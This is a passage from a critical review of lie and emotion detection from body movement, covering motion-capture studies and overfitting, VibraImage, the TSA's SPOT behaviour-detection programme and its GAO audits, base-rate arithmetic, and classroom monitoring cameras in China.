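The liars moved 9.87 cm per second on average and the truth-tellers 5.97. The gap was wider for the questions about the game (11.70 against 6.07) than for those about the money (8.03 against 5.87). The effect size (*d*) was about 1.1 for the game and 0.5 for the money, far above the median of 0.10 for the cues in DePaulo's review. The pattern was similar for every part of the body, though the result for the left leg did not meet the strict threshold the researchers set because they were testing six parts at once.

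Cultural background made no detectable difference to total movement. Sixty of the interviewees were South Asian and 30 were White British, but all studied or worked at the same English university, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have never lived in Britain.

Van der Zee and colleagues also asked the interviewees to rate twelve feelings after the interview, so their study, unlike the film and tennis collections, has a record of felt emotion. Liars reported more guilt, fear, anxiety, regret and unhappiness than truth-tellers. But only guilt and feeling penitential correlated with movement, and only during the game questions. The correlations were 0.247 and 0.260, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

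Even the correlation between guilt and movement may not mean that guilt makes people move. It covers all 90 interviewees, and the liars both felt guiltier and moved more, so some correlation would appear even if the guiltiest liars moved no more than the others. Its expected size is roughly the correlation between lying and guilt (about 0.52) multiplied by the correlation between lying and movement (about 0.50), or 0.26. The researchers found 0.247, which is not evidence that a machine measuring movement could tell which liars felt guilty.

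The role of mental effort is also unclear. Liars found their task harder than truth-tellers did, but people who reported more difficulty did not move more. The difference in movement between liars and truth-tellers was larger on the reversed questions, which suggests that effort did matter. But the game questions always ran backwards and came first, while the money questions always ran forwards, so the larger difference may instead reflect the topic, or liars settling down as the interview went on.

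### How 82% can come from chance

Van der Zee and colleagues then used these differences to classify each interviewee as a liar or a truth-teller. They used logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of lying. With two measurements per person, total movement during each topic, it classified 74.4% of the interviewees correctly, including 80.0% of the truth-tellers and 68.9% of the liars. With twelve measurements (each arm, each leg, the head and the torso, for both topics), it classified 82.2% correctly.

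The paper reports no test of the formula on people whose data were not used to build it. The software chooses the weights that best separate these 45 liars from these 45 truth-tellers, but people also differ in ways unrelated to lying. If a few of the liars habitually jiggle their left legs, the software will give the left leg more weight. Scoring the formula on the same people then makes it look more accurate than it would be on a new group with different habits. Learning peculiarities of the data that do not hold elsewhere is called *overfitting*.

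An invented example shows how easily a useless cue can seem to detect lies. Suppose five of ten people have lied, and a researcher tosses a coin for each person and records heads as "fidgets". The researcher then treats fidgeting as a sign of either lying or honesty, whichever fits the results better. This rule will classify at least eight of the ten people correctly about 11% of the time. If the researcher tries twelve coins, the chance that at least one does this well is about 75%. On ten new people, that coin will be right five times on average.

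Logistic regression does something similar when it adjusts twelve weights at once. By a standard approximation, a formula that combines twelve uninformative measurements of 90 people will seem about 65% accurate when tested on those same people, compared with about 56% for a formula that combines two. The 82.2% could therefore be inflated much more than the 74.4%.

In *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection*, Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere (2019) used simulations to show how methods that judge lies from words can look more accurate than they are. In a group of 40 people, a tool with 19 worthless indicators could appear up to 84% accurate. For a study of 80 people that reported 75%, they suggested a corrected estimate of about 63%. They also re-analysed real statements scored with SCAN, a method that some US agencies have taught their staff. Its accuracy fell from 61.5%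 to 51.3%, about chance, when they tested each statement with a formula fitted to the others. These corrections are averages for verbal research and can't be subtracted directly from a movement score, but the same statistics apply.

### Leaving each pair out in turn

Five years later, much the same team reanalysed the recordings in *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* (Poppe, van der Zee and colleagues, 2024). For each of the 90 pairs, they trained their software on the other 89 and tested it on the interviewee from the pair they had left out.

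The researchers computed 67 features for each moment of the interview. Thirty measured how much joints or body parts moved, 10 the angles of joints such as the elbow and knee, 12 the distances between pairs of joints, such as the two hands, and 15 how symmetrical the posture was. For each feature, they took the average, minimum, maximum, range and standard deviation (typical spread) over the interview, which gave 335 numbers.

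For each of these numbers, the software learned the average and spread among the liars and among the truth-tellers in the training data. It then assigned the new person to the group in which that person's value was more likely. The final classification was the majority result across all 335 numbers.

The vote was right in 60% of the sessions, each of which covered one topic. Accuracy rose to between 65.0% and 65.6% when the researchers kept only features that differed significantly between liars and truth-tellers in the training data. With 180 sessions from 90 people, a measured accuracy of 65% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 58% to 72%.

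Overfitting explains only part of the fall from 82% to 65%. The 2019 formula used a person's movements during both topics, while the 2024 software judged each topic separately. The new method also ignored relations between features, and Poppe and colleagues say a more sophisticated method might do better. Still, 65% is the better guide to how accurately movement in this interview would classify a new person, because each test used someone who was not in the training data.

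After the conversation, the interviewers had to decide whether their partner had lied, and they were right 52.8% of the time. An earlier version of *Mining Bodily Cues to Deception* breaks the results down by topic.

| Topic | Interviewers correct | Software correct | Liars the software caught | Truth-tellers it called liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer game | 44.4% | 67.8% | 25 of 45 | 9 of 45 |
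| £5 note | 61.1% | 62.2% | 20 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

The software clearly beat the interviewers on the game. On the money, it was right about 56 people and the interviewers about 55. It also missed more than half of those who had taken the note, and lying about that most resembles the kind of lie an investigator would care about.

Each side had an advantage. The interviewers could see faces and hear answers, while the software had only data on body joints. But the software had been trained on 89 labelled examples of the same interview, and nobody had told the interviewers that liars in this experiment tended to move more. A fairer comparison would first train the human judges on labelled recordings.

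### Which movements, and for how long

Accuracy depended heavily on how much of each interview the software analyzed at once. Poppe and colleagues tested windows of 1, 5, 10 and 30 seconds, 1 minute and the full two and a half minutes. One-second windows gave results barely better than chance, even though they provided about 150 times as many training examples as whole interviews. Accuracy rose with each longer window, by smaller and smaller amounts. The useful signal was thus a general restlessness that built up over minutes, rather than the brief telltale gestures that micro-gesture research looks for.

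The most accurate feature was a person's maximum posture asymmetry (69.4%), followed by average left shoulder movement (67.2%) and variation in the distance between the hands (66.7%). Fourteen of the 20 best features directly involved the left arm. Poppe and colleagues suggest this is because most participants gestured with the right hand, so its movements varied for many reasons and the left arm gave a steadier comparison.

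These rankings are less secure than the 65%. Anyone who tests 335 features and then lists the winners will include some that did well by chance, as with the twelve coins. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. Weak features also reduced accuracy, which peaked at around 25 features and fell as the researchers added more.

About 70% of the left-arm features and 63% of the right-arm features differed significantly between liars and truth-tellers, compared with 29% of the leg features. Ekman and Friesen's 1969 theory had predicted the opposite, because it held that people guard their legs and feet least. However, features from each body part classified people with nearly equal accuracy, between 57% and 60%.

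Cameras measure joints less precisely than suits do. To imitate this, Poppe and colleagues added random errors to the test data, and accuracy declined steadily as the errors grew. In the earlier version of the analysis, errors as large as the normal variation between people reduced accuracy to about 57%.

### Liars who moved less

A smaller experiment found the reverse of the Lancaster result. Its participants believed they were in a study of balance and mathematical ability. The experimenters promised £5 to anyone who did better on a second maths test, made that test hard enough that people would do worse, and let participants report their own performance. Then a friendly junior researcher knocked a laptop off a table, apparently by accident. Her unpleasant senior colleague returned to find it broken and asked whether the participant had seen anything. About 60% of the participants lied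 in each situation, though nobody had told them to.

Duran, Dale and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the movement dynamics of deception*, re-analysed motion-capture data from 28 of these people. Those who lied moved their arms and head less than those who told the truth. The amount of upper-face movement did not differ between the two groups, but its pattern over time did.

The researchers measured patterns in movement in two ways. The first is how often a movement's return to an earlier state is part of a longer repeated sequence. A high share means the movement is regular and stable. The second, entropy, measures how often short patterns continue differently when they recur. A high value means the movement is less predictable. The researchers checked that this held when they averaged the recording over longer and longer stretches, which would smooth out noise.

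By these measures, liars moved their upper faces in less stable and more complex ways, and their arms showed a similar but weaker tendency. Duran and colleagues call the results subtle and interpret them as a sign of flexibility, since a liar has to be ready for the next question. The entropy result for the face just misses significance on the usual two-sided test. They did not report how many individuals the measures could classify.

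The participants chose whether to lie, which makes the lies more natural but the comparison weaker. Neither the liars nor the truth-tellers moved differently during the dangerous question than during the harmless one just before it. Duran and colleagues suggest that people who meant to lie were already bracing for it. Van der Zee and colleagues point out that people who choose to lie may move less anyway.

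Other differences between the experiments could explain why the Lancaster liars fidgeted and the laptop liars held still. The Lancaster liars sat, had time to prepare and talked for minutes, while the laptop witnesses stood and answered one unexpected question. Whatever the reason, software trained on the Lancaster recordings to treat restlessness as a sign of lying would probably have classified many of the laptop liars as honest.

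Children don't clearly fit either pattern. Serras Pereira, Cozijn and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing a Perceptual and an Automated Vision-Based Method for Lie Detection*, filmed six- and seven-year-olds describing an object hidden behind their backs, first truthfully and then in two rounds of lies. Software that measured changes between video frames found no more movement in the first round of lies than in the truthful one, but more in the second. The children may have moved more because they were lying, or because it was the last round of a long game. Adults who watched silent clips were more likely to judge a clip a lie when the child moved more (a correlation of 0.46), much as the nurses' observers had taken long adaptors for tension.

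### Walking with a secret

Seated interviews are of little use for monitoring people in places like station concourses, so some researchers have studied gait. For *The Liar's Walk* (2019), Randhavane, Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 162 people on a university campus and had them walk through the lobby of an academic building. Each walked to a chair, picked up an object, exchanged it for a package with a stranger in a hoodie, left the package on the chair and walked back. In the natural condition, the object was a bundle of computer science papers. In the deceptive condition, it was a large roll of money hidden under the chair, the stranger wore sunglasses with the hood up, and the participant was told to keep the onlookers from noticing.

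Cameras recorded up to four walks per person. The researchers extracted joint positions from 556 usable videos, then added mirrored and time-shifted copies to reach 2,224 examples. They trained a neural network on the joint positions, standard gait measurements such as stride length, and gestures that people had marked by hand. The network classified 88.41% of the test examples correctly, compared with about 55% for always answering "deceptive". The University of Maryland's news item *Who's walking deceptively?* (2020) gave the figure as 93.4%.

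The 88.41% comes from a random split of the examples, so the network could have been trained on a mirrored copy of a walk it was then tested on. It scored 85.06% on people it had not seen, which suggests that recognising individuals accounts for little of the first score. The researchers report the second result in one sentence, without the number of people tested.

A greater problem is that the label "deceptive" may not capture real deception. The object differed only on the second of the four walks, so it can't account for the whole result, but the instructions and the stranger's appearance affected participants throughout. Young people who had just been told to smuggle money past onlookers may have acted out a smuggler's walk. They looked around more than the others, put their hands in their pockets more and checked their phones, though someone who truly wanted to avoid attention might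 not look around. The network may therefore have learned how students act when they pretend to be furtive. Randhavane and colleagues note that the stakes were low and the participants knew the context, and they call their results preliminary.

The experiment used gait on the assumption that people control it less than the face. Ekman and Friesen had left gait out of leakage theory because they thought people could easily change how they walk. The experiment does not show which view is right, because nobody asked the participants to disguise their walk.

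*The Walk of Guilt* (2024) used a more convincing pretext. Participants thought they were in a job interview experiment, and some received written instructions to steal a phone. Cameras, a wrist sensor and a microphone then recorded all the participants as they went down and up a staircase to sign an attendance sheet. The study analysed 16 "thieves" and 17 innocent participants, and tested its classifiers on people who were not in the training data. Accuracy averaged 60% across combinations of signals and methods, and the best combination reached 88%. With 33 people and many combinations, the best result was probably partly luck, so the average is the safer figure. It is close to the result for the Lancaster interviews.

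### From one setting to another

Software can learn the peculiarities of an experiment even when it is tested on new people, because the training and test participants all sat in the same room and answered the same questions.

Poppe and colleagues could test how the software handled a small change of setting by training it on one topic and testing it on the other. Software trained on the game was right about the £5 note 58.9% of the time, compared with 63.3% for software trained on the note. Accuracy did not drop in the other direction, where software trained on the note scored 68.9% on the game, perhaps because the liars' restlessness was easier to see there.

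Accuracy falls further when the test data differ more from the training data. *DecepGPT* (2026), a lie detector that uses both video and sound, correctly classified 87.8% of recordings from real trials. When it was trained on two deception datasets and tested on a third, its accuracy averaged 60.1% across the three possible combinations, compared with 51.9% for a basic version of the same system. *SVC 2026* (2026), which reports on a competition in detecting lies from several kinds of signal, likewise concludes that differences between datasets remain difficult to handle.

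These systems use voices and faces as well as bodies, so a system using movement alone would probably transfer even less well. Nobody has tested the Lancaster software on liars from another experiment, although the team has made its recordings public so that others can try. Poppe and colleagues also note that liars are much rarer outside the laboratory than the one in two they assumed, so a larger share of the people flagged would be honest.

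### What a test of concealed emotion would need

These systems all label behaviour as "lie" or "truth", or as "deceptive" or "natural", rather than naming an emotion. A person who lies without any feeling belongs in the same category as one who lies in terror. A traveller who hid grief at an airport but answered every question honestly would count as a truth-teller in all of these experiments, so even a system that classified everyone correctly would not detect the grief.

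The participants were also not trying to fool a sensor. The Lancaster interviewees could enter the prize draw by convincing a person, so they had no reason to care what the suit recorded. The obvious countermeasure is to sit still, because moving less than the average liar makes a person look more honest to the software. It is unknown whether people can stay still for several minutes while inventing answers. Duran and colleagues write that the fine structure of movement is "certainly outside of conscious control", but their participants did not know anyone would analyse it and had no chance to try controlling it.

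A test of concealed emotion could add to the nurses' experiment the conditions it lacked. Some participants would watch a disturbing film and others a neutral one, and within each group some would describe their feelings frankly while others hid them. If the software detects disgust, it should pick out the people who saw the disturbing film, whether or not they are hiding their feelings. If it detects the effort of hiding, it should pick out the concealers, whichever film they saw. Another group would watch the neutral film and pretend to be disgusted, to test whether the software mistakes faked disgust for real disgust. Everyone would report privately what they felt, since a film doesn't disgust all viewers equally.

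One precedent for detecting faked feelings concerns the face. According to Van der Zee and colleagues, software used by Bartlett and colleagues (2014) identified deceptive facial expressions of pain 85% of the time, while people did no better than 55%. An equivalent test for the body would use only joint positions, without the face, voice or surroundings.

Half of the concealers could learn which movements the software measures and practise with its verdicts in front of them, while the other half would know only that a camera was running. Paying concealers each time the software misjudged them would give them a reason to try. People who answered frankly should lose money if the software misjudged them, so that they would fear a wrong verdict too.

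The developers would have to finalize the software before seeing any of these people, and ideally train it in one laboratory and test it in another. The study would also have to be much larger than the Lancaster experiment, which had 45 liars. If the software were right about 65% of uninformed concealers and 55% of those who knew how it worked, researchers would need about 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

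## Security screening: VibraImage and the US airport behaviour programme

Police forces, airports and event organisers already screen people for hidden feelings or intentions by watching how they move, although nobody has run the kind of test just described. Two of these efforts are well documented. VibraImage, a Russian computer system, scores people's emotions from tiny head movements. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the country's airport checkpoints, trained officers to look for signs of stress, fear and deception. Both efforts treat signs of stress as possible signs of bad intent.

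### From head movements to a "suspect" score

Viktor Minkin, a Russian biometrics specialist, has developed VibraImage through his company, ELSYS, since about 2000. The neck muscles and the circulation of blood keep even a resting head moving slightly. *Comparative study of an ai-based visual psychophysiological analysis platform and self-report scales*, a clinical study of a related system, gives the size of these movements as between a hundredth of a millimetre and a millimetre. Traditional systems of this type estimate them from the differences between successive video frames. In marketing material quoted in Biometric Update's *Shake your head all you want*, ELSYS promises that ten seconds of ordinary surveillance video will reveal "all human emotions".

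VibraImage scores people for aggression, stress, tension, charm, neuroticism and extroversion, and combines the first three into a "suspect" score. In *Suspect AI*, James Wright (2020), a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, describes taking the test at the Tokyo office of ELSYS's Japanese affiliate. He scored 52.4 for aggression, just above the company's normal range of 20 to 50, and 29.2 for stress, within the normal range of 20 to 40. A director told him that he was potentially "a very aggressive person" and probably did not know it.

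None of these three is a measure of intention. Even if the software measured all of them perfectly, a traveller who is afraid of flying could score high and a calm thief could score low.

Minkin justifies the scores with two theories. The first is a "vestibulo-emotional reflex", in which emotions affect the vestibular system, which keeps the body balanced, and so change the small movements of the head. The second, a "thermodynamic model of emotions", links emotional states to how much energy the muscles use. Even if emotions affect balance, the designers of the scores would also need to know which movements go with which emotion, and how often the same movements have another cause, such as cold, illness or coffee. Wright found no coherent explanation of why a given intensity of movement should indicate a particular mix of emotions.

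### Olympic Games, police and nuclear plants

Security staff used VibraImage to look for suspicious people at the 2014 Sochi and 2018 Pyeongchang Winter Olympics, the 2018 football World Cup and major Russian airports. In Japan, according to Wright, the security company ALSOK used it at the 2016 G7 summit, sports events and theme parks, and the electronics company NEC used it to vet staff at nuclear power stations. South Korean police helped to study it as a contactless lie detector. Chinese police have certified it and used it to choose people for questioning and detention. Much of the information about Japan comes from managers at the company that sells the system there.

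It is less clear how much the scores influenced decisions in these places. ELSYS says that 1,000 inspectors at Sochi analysed 3 million visitors a month with 95% accuracy. Biometric Update points out that most of the people caught had contraband or no ticket, and that the inspectors may not have used VibraImage to choose whom to stop. The 95% figure also means little unless ELSYS says what share of visitors were breaking a rule.

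Wright's account of security use dates from 2020, and more recent work has taken the method into medicine. *Evaluation of comorbid psychological disorders in functional gastrointestinal disorders patients* is a plan for a clinical trial that uses "vibraimage technology" from a Beijing company to look for psychological disorders in people with stomach and bowel complaints. The software calculates vibration by a different method from the frame-by-frame comparison, so two systems that share the name may not measure the same thing.

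Security agencies and vendors remain interested in the idea. HTX, the Singapore government's science and technology agency for security, describes a project that films people in crowds to infer their emotions from tiny vibrations of their faces and necks. SecurityInfoWatch's August 2026 product listing, *emotivae video analysis*, advertises software to predict aggression, theft and self-harm from signals including posture, gestures and deliberately suppressed facial expressions.

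### What the published evidence contains

In January 2020, Wright found 287 results for "vibraimage" on Google Scholar. People with a commercial interest in the system had written a large proportion of them, and 41 came from two conferences that ELSYS organised and hosted. Very few had appeared in journals with rigorous peer review.

Many of the papers took the reflex for granted and reported the scores of various groups of people. Minkin and Yana Nikolaenko, ELSYS's chief psychologist, introduced the reflex in a 2008 article that describes how the system works but gives no evidence that the reflex exists. In 2017 the two tested people they labelled "drinkers", "criminals" and "lawyers" and sorted them into personality types. The data looked random to Wright, but Minkin and Nikolaenko suggested that the method could help to identify people predisposed to commit crimes. They conceded that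 they had not investigated its accuracy.

The publications also do not explain how the software learned to connect movements with emotions. A manager at the Japanese affiliate told Wright that the data came from Soviet experiments on about 100,000 people, in which researchers exposed some subjects to cold to see how they vibrated. Minkin's publications on VibraImage do not mention such data. If the manager's account is true, the scores rest on unethical experiments that outsiders cannot inspect; otherwise, their origin is unknown.

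Two papers tried to check the scores. In the first, Minkin compared versions of the VibraImage software and found that their measurements differed very little, which shows that the scores are reliable but not that they are valid. In the second, researchers at Kagawa University in Japan, who had no apparent commercial tie to ELSYS, compared the scores with established psychological tests and found almost no statistically significant correlations. They concluded that they did not know what the system was measuring and therefore could not rule out that it detects suspicious people.

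Minkin replied to Wright's criticisms in a statement to The Conversation, where Wright had summarised them, and in a separate technical response. He said that VibraImage is not AI but rests on "understandable physics" and "transparent equations". He also suggested that people suspect a fake because the technology looks fantastic and comes from Russia. Transparent equations would let outsiders check how the software turns a video into a number. Checking whether the number labelled "aggression" measures aggression would still require comparing the scores with other evidence of how aggressive people are.

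### When every disagreement counts as concealment

VibraImage's scores are hard to check against what people say about themselves, because ELSYS markets the system as a better guide than self-report. The Japanese affiliate's brochure says it can quantify "the unconscious parts of the person" without relying on self-assessment or on other people's opinions. If someone with a high aggression score agrees that he is aggressive, the score seems right, but if he disagrees, he may be hiding his aggression or be unaware of it, as the director supposed of Wright. Minkin and Nikolaenko even took differences between people's written answers and their head movements as a sign that the system reveals hidden truths. Random numbers would also differ from people's answers, so these differences don't show that the system works.

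A defender can dismiss the Kagawa result in the same way, by saying the psychological tests recorded only what people knew about themselves or were willing to admit. Predictions of crime are equally hard to refute. If the police detain someone the system marked as a likely criminal and no crime follows, supporters can say the detention prevented one.

Self-reports can be wrong, and someone hiding a feeling will not reveal it to a security officer. But researchers can test a claim about hidden feelings only if its supporters say beforehand what result would count against it. Researchers could start with people who have no reason to hide anything and who report their feelings anonymously. A working system should mostly agree with these reports, and supporters could not blame disagreements on concealment. The experiment with disturbing and neutral films, proposed earlier for movement software,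 would not depend on self-reports. Wright's review contains no such test of VibraImage.

### Officers with a points list

The US airport programme is far better documented because government auditors could examine its data. The fullest account is *Aviation Security* (2013), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. TSA began testing the programme, Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), in 2003 and introduced it nationally in 2007. By 2012 about 3,000 behaviour detection officers were working at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million. Paul Ekman, co-author of the leakage theory, advised on it, and according to Wright it used some of his techniques.

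Officers worked in pairs. They watched passengers in the queue, exchanged a few words with some, and awarded points for particular behaviours and features of appearance. TSA estimated that an officer could assess an average passenger in less than 30 seconds. Officers learned 94 indicators, and a leaked checklist described by Democracy Now! includes fidgeting, whistling and throat clearing. When a passenger's points reached a set threshold, the officers searched the passenger and their bags and tried to start a casual conversation. This took 13 minutes on average. If the passenger then gained more points, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

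### The 2013 audit

The figure cited earlier, that people detect deception 54% of the time, comes from GAO's review of more than 400 studies. GAO also describes a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Security officials there were more likely to question passengers further if the programme had selected them for their behaviour than if researchers had picked them at random. But the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers of similar appearance. They concluded that the original difference was "more the result of profiling" than of observing behaviour.

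SPOT officers also applied the indicators inconsistently. GAO interviewed 25 officers, and 21 said that colleagues could interpret certain behaviours differently. Over two years, officers' referral rates ranged from 0 to 26 passengers per 160 hours worked. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined, including experience.

TSA defended the programme with a 2011 study commissioned by its parent department, Homeland Security, which found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, such as one carrying forged documents or illegal items. GAO found several flaws that could have exaggerated this advantage. Officers knew which passengers had been selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers selected for their behaviour also began the search with the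 points they had already collected, while the others began at or near zero. Officers called the police at the same total for both groups, so passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to meet a police officer and risk arrest. At one airport, officers called out numbers that came to mind instead of following the random procedure.

The study also reported that 14 of 41 behavioural indicators were more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO analysed the full set of records, it found that 18 indicators were positively related to at least one high-risk outcome, but 20 were negatively related to at least one. Some behaviours that officers had learned to treat as suspicious were therefore more common among passengers who were low-risk. GAO considered the records too unreliable to show which indicators worked.

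Officers at the 49 airports that GAO analysed referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening in two years. They passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those referred. The reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency. Air marshals forwarded between 50 and 60 referrals to other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned the results. The figures also exclude dangerous passengers whom the officers failed to notice.

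GAO recommended that TSA limit funding until the agency had scientific evidence that the indicators worked. Homeland Security refused, saying that GAO had overlooked unpublished research, which security concerns had kept out of journals, and that the published studies did not reflect conditions in airports. It also feared that disrupting one layer of security could weaken the others. GAO replied that it had read the research the department supplied, including a classified review, and that some of the published studies involved high stakes, such as a police interview with an accused murderer.

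The department also argued that SPOT was meant only to find people who showed fear or stress and send them for closer screening, not to identify liars or terrorists. On this description, SPOT was emotion recognition by human observers, so its value for security depended on whether people who plan harm are more frightened or stressed than other passengers. GAO pointed out that TSA's own strategic plan described the aim as finding people with "the intent to do harm".

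### The 2017 audit

TSA later reduced the programme's funding and shortened its list to 36 indicators, including the way a person swallows and how wide the eyes are open. It collected 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that only three of these sources provided valid evidence, which together supported eight of the indicators. Most of the others (137) were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police or industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Only 20 sources reported original research. Of these, five did not meet accepted research standards and twelve were not relevant to the indicators TSA cited them for.

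TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28 indicators after ten years of using such signs nationwide, though this result does not show that they are useless. The programme still cost $186 million and employed about 2,400 officers, according to BuzzFeed. GAO noted in a separate report on TSA's security measures that the agency had effectiveness data for baggage checks and explosives-detection dogs but none for behaviour detection.

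TSA kept the method and began training screeners to use the revised indicators in August 2017, as HSToday reports. The opening criticism at a House of Representatives hearing was that TSA had scaled the programme back but still had not provided sufficient evidence of a security benefit (U.S. Congress, 2019).

### One correct flag in 345

Better indicators would not remove the difficulty that very few passengers are hiding anything that matters to security. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 travellers have something to hide, and that a detector is right about 74.4% of them and about 74.4% of everyone else. The figure is the accuracy of the simpler formula that the Lancaster researchers fitted to their interviewees' movements. The detector flags 7.44 of the 10 people, on average, and 25.6% of the other 9,990, which is about 2,557. By Bayes' rule:

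P(hiding something | flag) = 7.44 ÷ (7.44 + 2,557.44) = 0.0029

About one flag in 345 is correct. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy. Human observers scored 54%, and the later Lancaster software scored roughly 65% on unseen people. The 95% is ELSYS's claim for Sochi, assumed here to hold for both groups.

| Accuracy in both groups | Flagged among the 10 with something to hide | Flagged among the 9,990 others | Correct flags |
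|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5.4 | 4,595 | 1 in 852 |
| 65% | 6.5 | 3,497 | 1 in 539 |
| 74.4% | 7.4 | 2,557 | 1 in 345 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 500 | 1 in 54 |

A flag from the 74.4% detector raises the probability that a traveller is hiding something from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 345. But for half of the flags to be right, the detector could flag only about seven of the 9,990 innocent travellers, which means correctly clearing about 99.93% of them.

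Accuracy in an airport would probably be lower than the Lancaster study's 74.4%, which overfitting may have inflated. The Lancaster interviewees sat in sensor suits for five minutes, whereas travellers walk, carry bags and may be in view for only a few seconds. Many innocent travellers are late, tired or afraid of flying, so they may move more like the Lancaster liars than the truth-tellers, and a smuggler or attacker can rehearse.

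The assumed base rate is also generous if the detector is meant to find attackers rather than everyone with a secret. If 10 travellers in 10 million were planning an attack, about one in 344,000 of the same detector's flags would be correct.

### When a flag prompts a second look

Defenders of screening can accept all of these numbers. Homeland Security argued that SPOT sent people for closer inspection and did not declare them guilty. A metal detector also stops many harmless travellers, and few people regard each alarm as an accusation. In the example, the 2,565 people flagged would include about seven of the ten who have something to hide, compared with two or three if the same number were chosen at random. If the second look is quick and reliable, flagging people this way makes the search more efficient.

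When a metal detector sounds, a search can settle the matter by finding the belt buckle that caused the alarm. Searching someone who looks stressed may turn up a weapon or a forged passport, but it cannot establish why the person is stressed or what they intend. An attacker who carries nothing suspicious that day would pass the search, and an innocent traveller may be unable to prove that they were only afraid of flying.

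At SPOT's average of 13 minutes each, second inspections of the 2,557 innocent people would also take about 554 hours for every 10,000 travellers. An operator could raise the threshold to flag fewer people, but would then miss more of the ten.

The first look can also influence the second. An officer who knows that a passenger behaved suspiciously may search harder and judge an ambiguous answer more harshly, which was one of GAO's objections to the 2011 study. Some users of VibraImage can also do more than take a second look. Wright reports that ALSOK used it to find people it might refuse entry or detain, and that Chinese police used it directly to detain people.

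False flags also fall unevenly. A detector that wrongly flags 25.6% of innocent travellers might flag different people each day, or the same people on every trip because they habitually fidget or have a tremor. People who have had bad experiences with the police may be visibly tense around uniformed officers, and those experiences are more common in some groups than in others.

Human screeners can add their own prejudice. An internal TSA investigation at Newark airport concluded that a manager had directed some profiling by race, ethnicity or nationality, and TSA fired the manager. Five of the 25 officers GAO interviewed for its 2013 audit said profiling was happening at their airports, and seven other officers contacted the auditors to report it. At Boston's airport, the department's inspector general found no indication that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas, but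 found evidence of "appearance profiling". GAO could not measure the extent of the problem because the referral database did not record passengers' race.

In 2019 testimony, GAO reported that a TSA office had reviewed 2,059 civil rights complaints made between October 2015 and February 2018 and found indications of potential discrimination and unprofessional conduct in 1,066 of them. Such complaints can concern any part of airport screening, so they do not show how much of the problem came from behaviour detection. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that the checklists supervisors used to oversee behaviour detection did not include looking for signs of profiling.

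Software would at least apply the same rule to everyone, which is an advantage over officers who make up their own. But if groups differ in how they usually move, or in how nervous they are around the police, the same rule will wrongly flag some groups more often. Checking for this would require a record of whom the system flagged, what the second look found, and which groups the wrongly flagged people belonged to. The published report on a Chinese police trial of VibraImage describes its successes but doesn't give the number of false flags.

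## Workplaces and classrooms where people know they are being read

Employees and pupils can spend months in front of the same camera, whereas airline passengers pass behaviour detection officers within moments and may never notice them. Many employees and pupils know that software is scoring them and that a low score has consequences, so they have a reason to control the emotions they show and plenty of time to practise.

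### Jobs that require a display

In 1979 the sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term *emotional labour* for the work of producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it, as when a waiter smiles after hearing bad news. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, describe two ways of doing it. In *surface acting*, people change their expression but not the feeling. In *deep acting*, they try to change the feeling itself, as the waiter might by thinking about a favourite holiday to cheer himself up. Boyd and Andalibi cite studies linking emotional labour to stress, burnout and lower job satisfaction.

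In deep acting, workers try to feel the emotion they display. If a waiter succeeds in making himself feel cheerful for his shift, a system that labels him cheerful is right. Monitoring can encourage either deep acting or surface acting, in which workers display an emotion without trying to feel it.

### The cameras at Hangzhou No. 11

In May 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 High School in eastern China made headlines with a "smart classroom behaviour management system". Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) gives the fullest account. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of video surveillance equipment, developed the system, which used cameras above the blackboard. It sorted pupils' behaviour into six types (reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising a hand and lying on the desk) and their faces into seven expressions, such as happy, disappointed and scared.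 A screen on the classroom wall displayed each pupil's score, and a huge screen in the hallway showed each class's attention level for the whole school to compare.

The principal, Ni Ziyuan, said the cameras captured pupils in their most natural state because, unlike a teaching assistant, they did not interrupt the lesson. But one pupil told Sixth Tone that his classmates did not dare to nap or even yawn, and spent lessons trying to stay awake. During breaks, he said, "We all collapse on the desks, sleeping." Another pupil said he no longer dared to let his mind wander, Louise Moon reported in the South China Morning Post.

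The second pupil may really have paid more attention, while the first and his friends had only learned to look awake. On camera, they would all be sitting up with their eyes open. The China Project's *No sleeping in class* relays a Chinese news report that pupils had become more focused, and the school's vice principal also spoke of positive effects, but neither account includes a test of what pupils learned or how closely they followed the lessons.

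Posture can mislead even when nobody is pretending. He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, gave Sixth Tone the example of a pupil whose head is down on the desk because he is looking for a pen. She added that Chinese pupils are often reserved, so a blank face may mean little.

By early 2019 the school had scaled back its system. The vice principal said the updated version no longer evaluated facial expressions and gave a negative score only to pupils it detected lying on the desk. This reduced the thirteen categories to one, a visible behavior that can be identified without inferring feelings.

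Hanwang, a rival company, had installed a similar system at a school near Beijing where most pupils did not know what the camera was for. A teacher said the school wanted to avoid obstruction from reluctant pupils and parents. Pupils who don't know a camera's purpose have no reason to perform for it, so secrecy protects the readings from faking, but it also denies pupils the chance to refuse.

### Why a rewarded posture loses its meaning

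Suppose that 20 pupils in a class of 30 are interested in the lesson and sit upright. Of the ten who are bored, five slump. A camera system that counts upright pupils as attentive reports an attention level of 25 out of 30, or 83%. The school then starts to penalise slumping, and four of the five slumping pupils sit up. The reported attention level rises to 29 out of 30, or 97%, although the same ten pupils are still bored.

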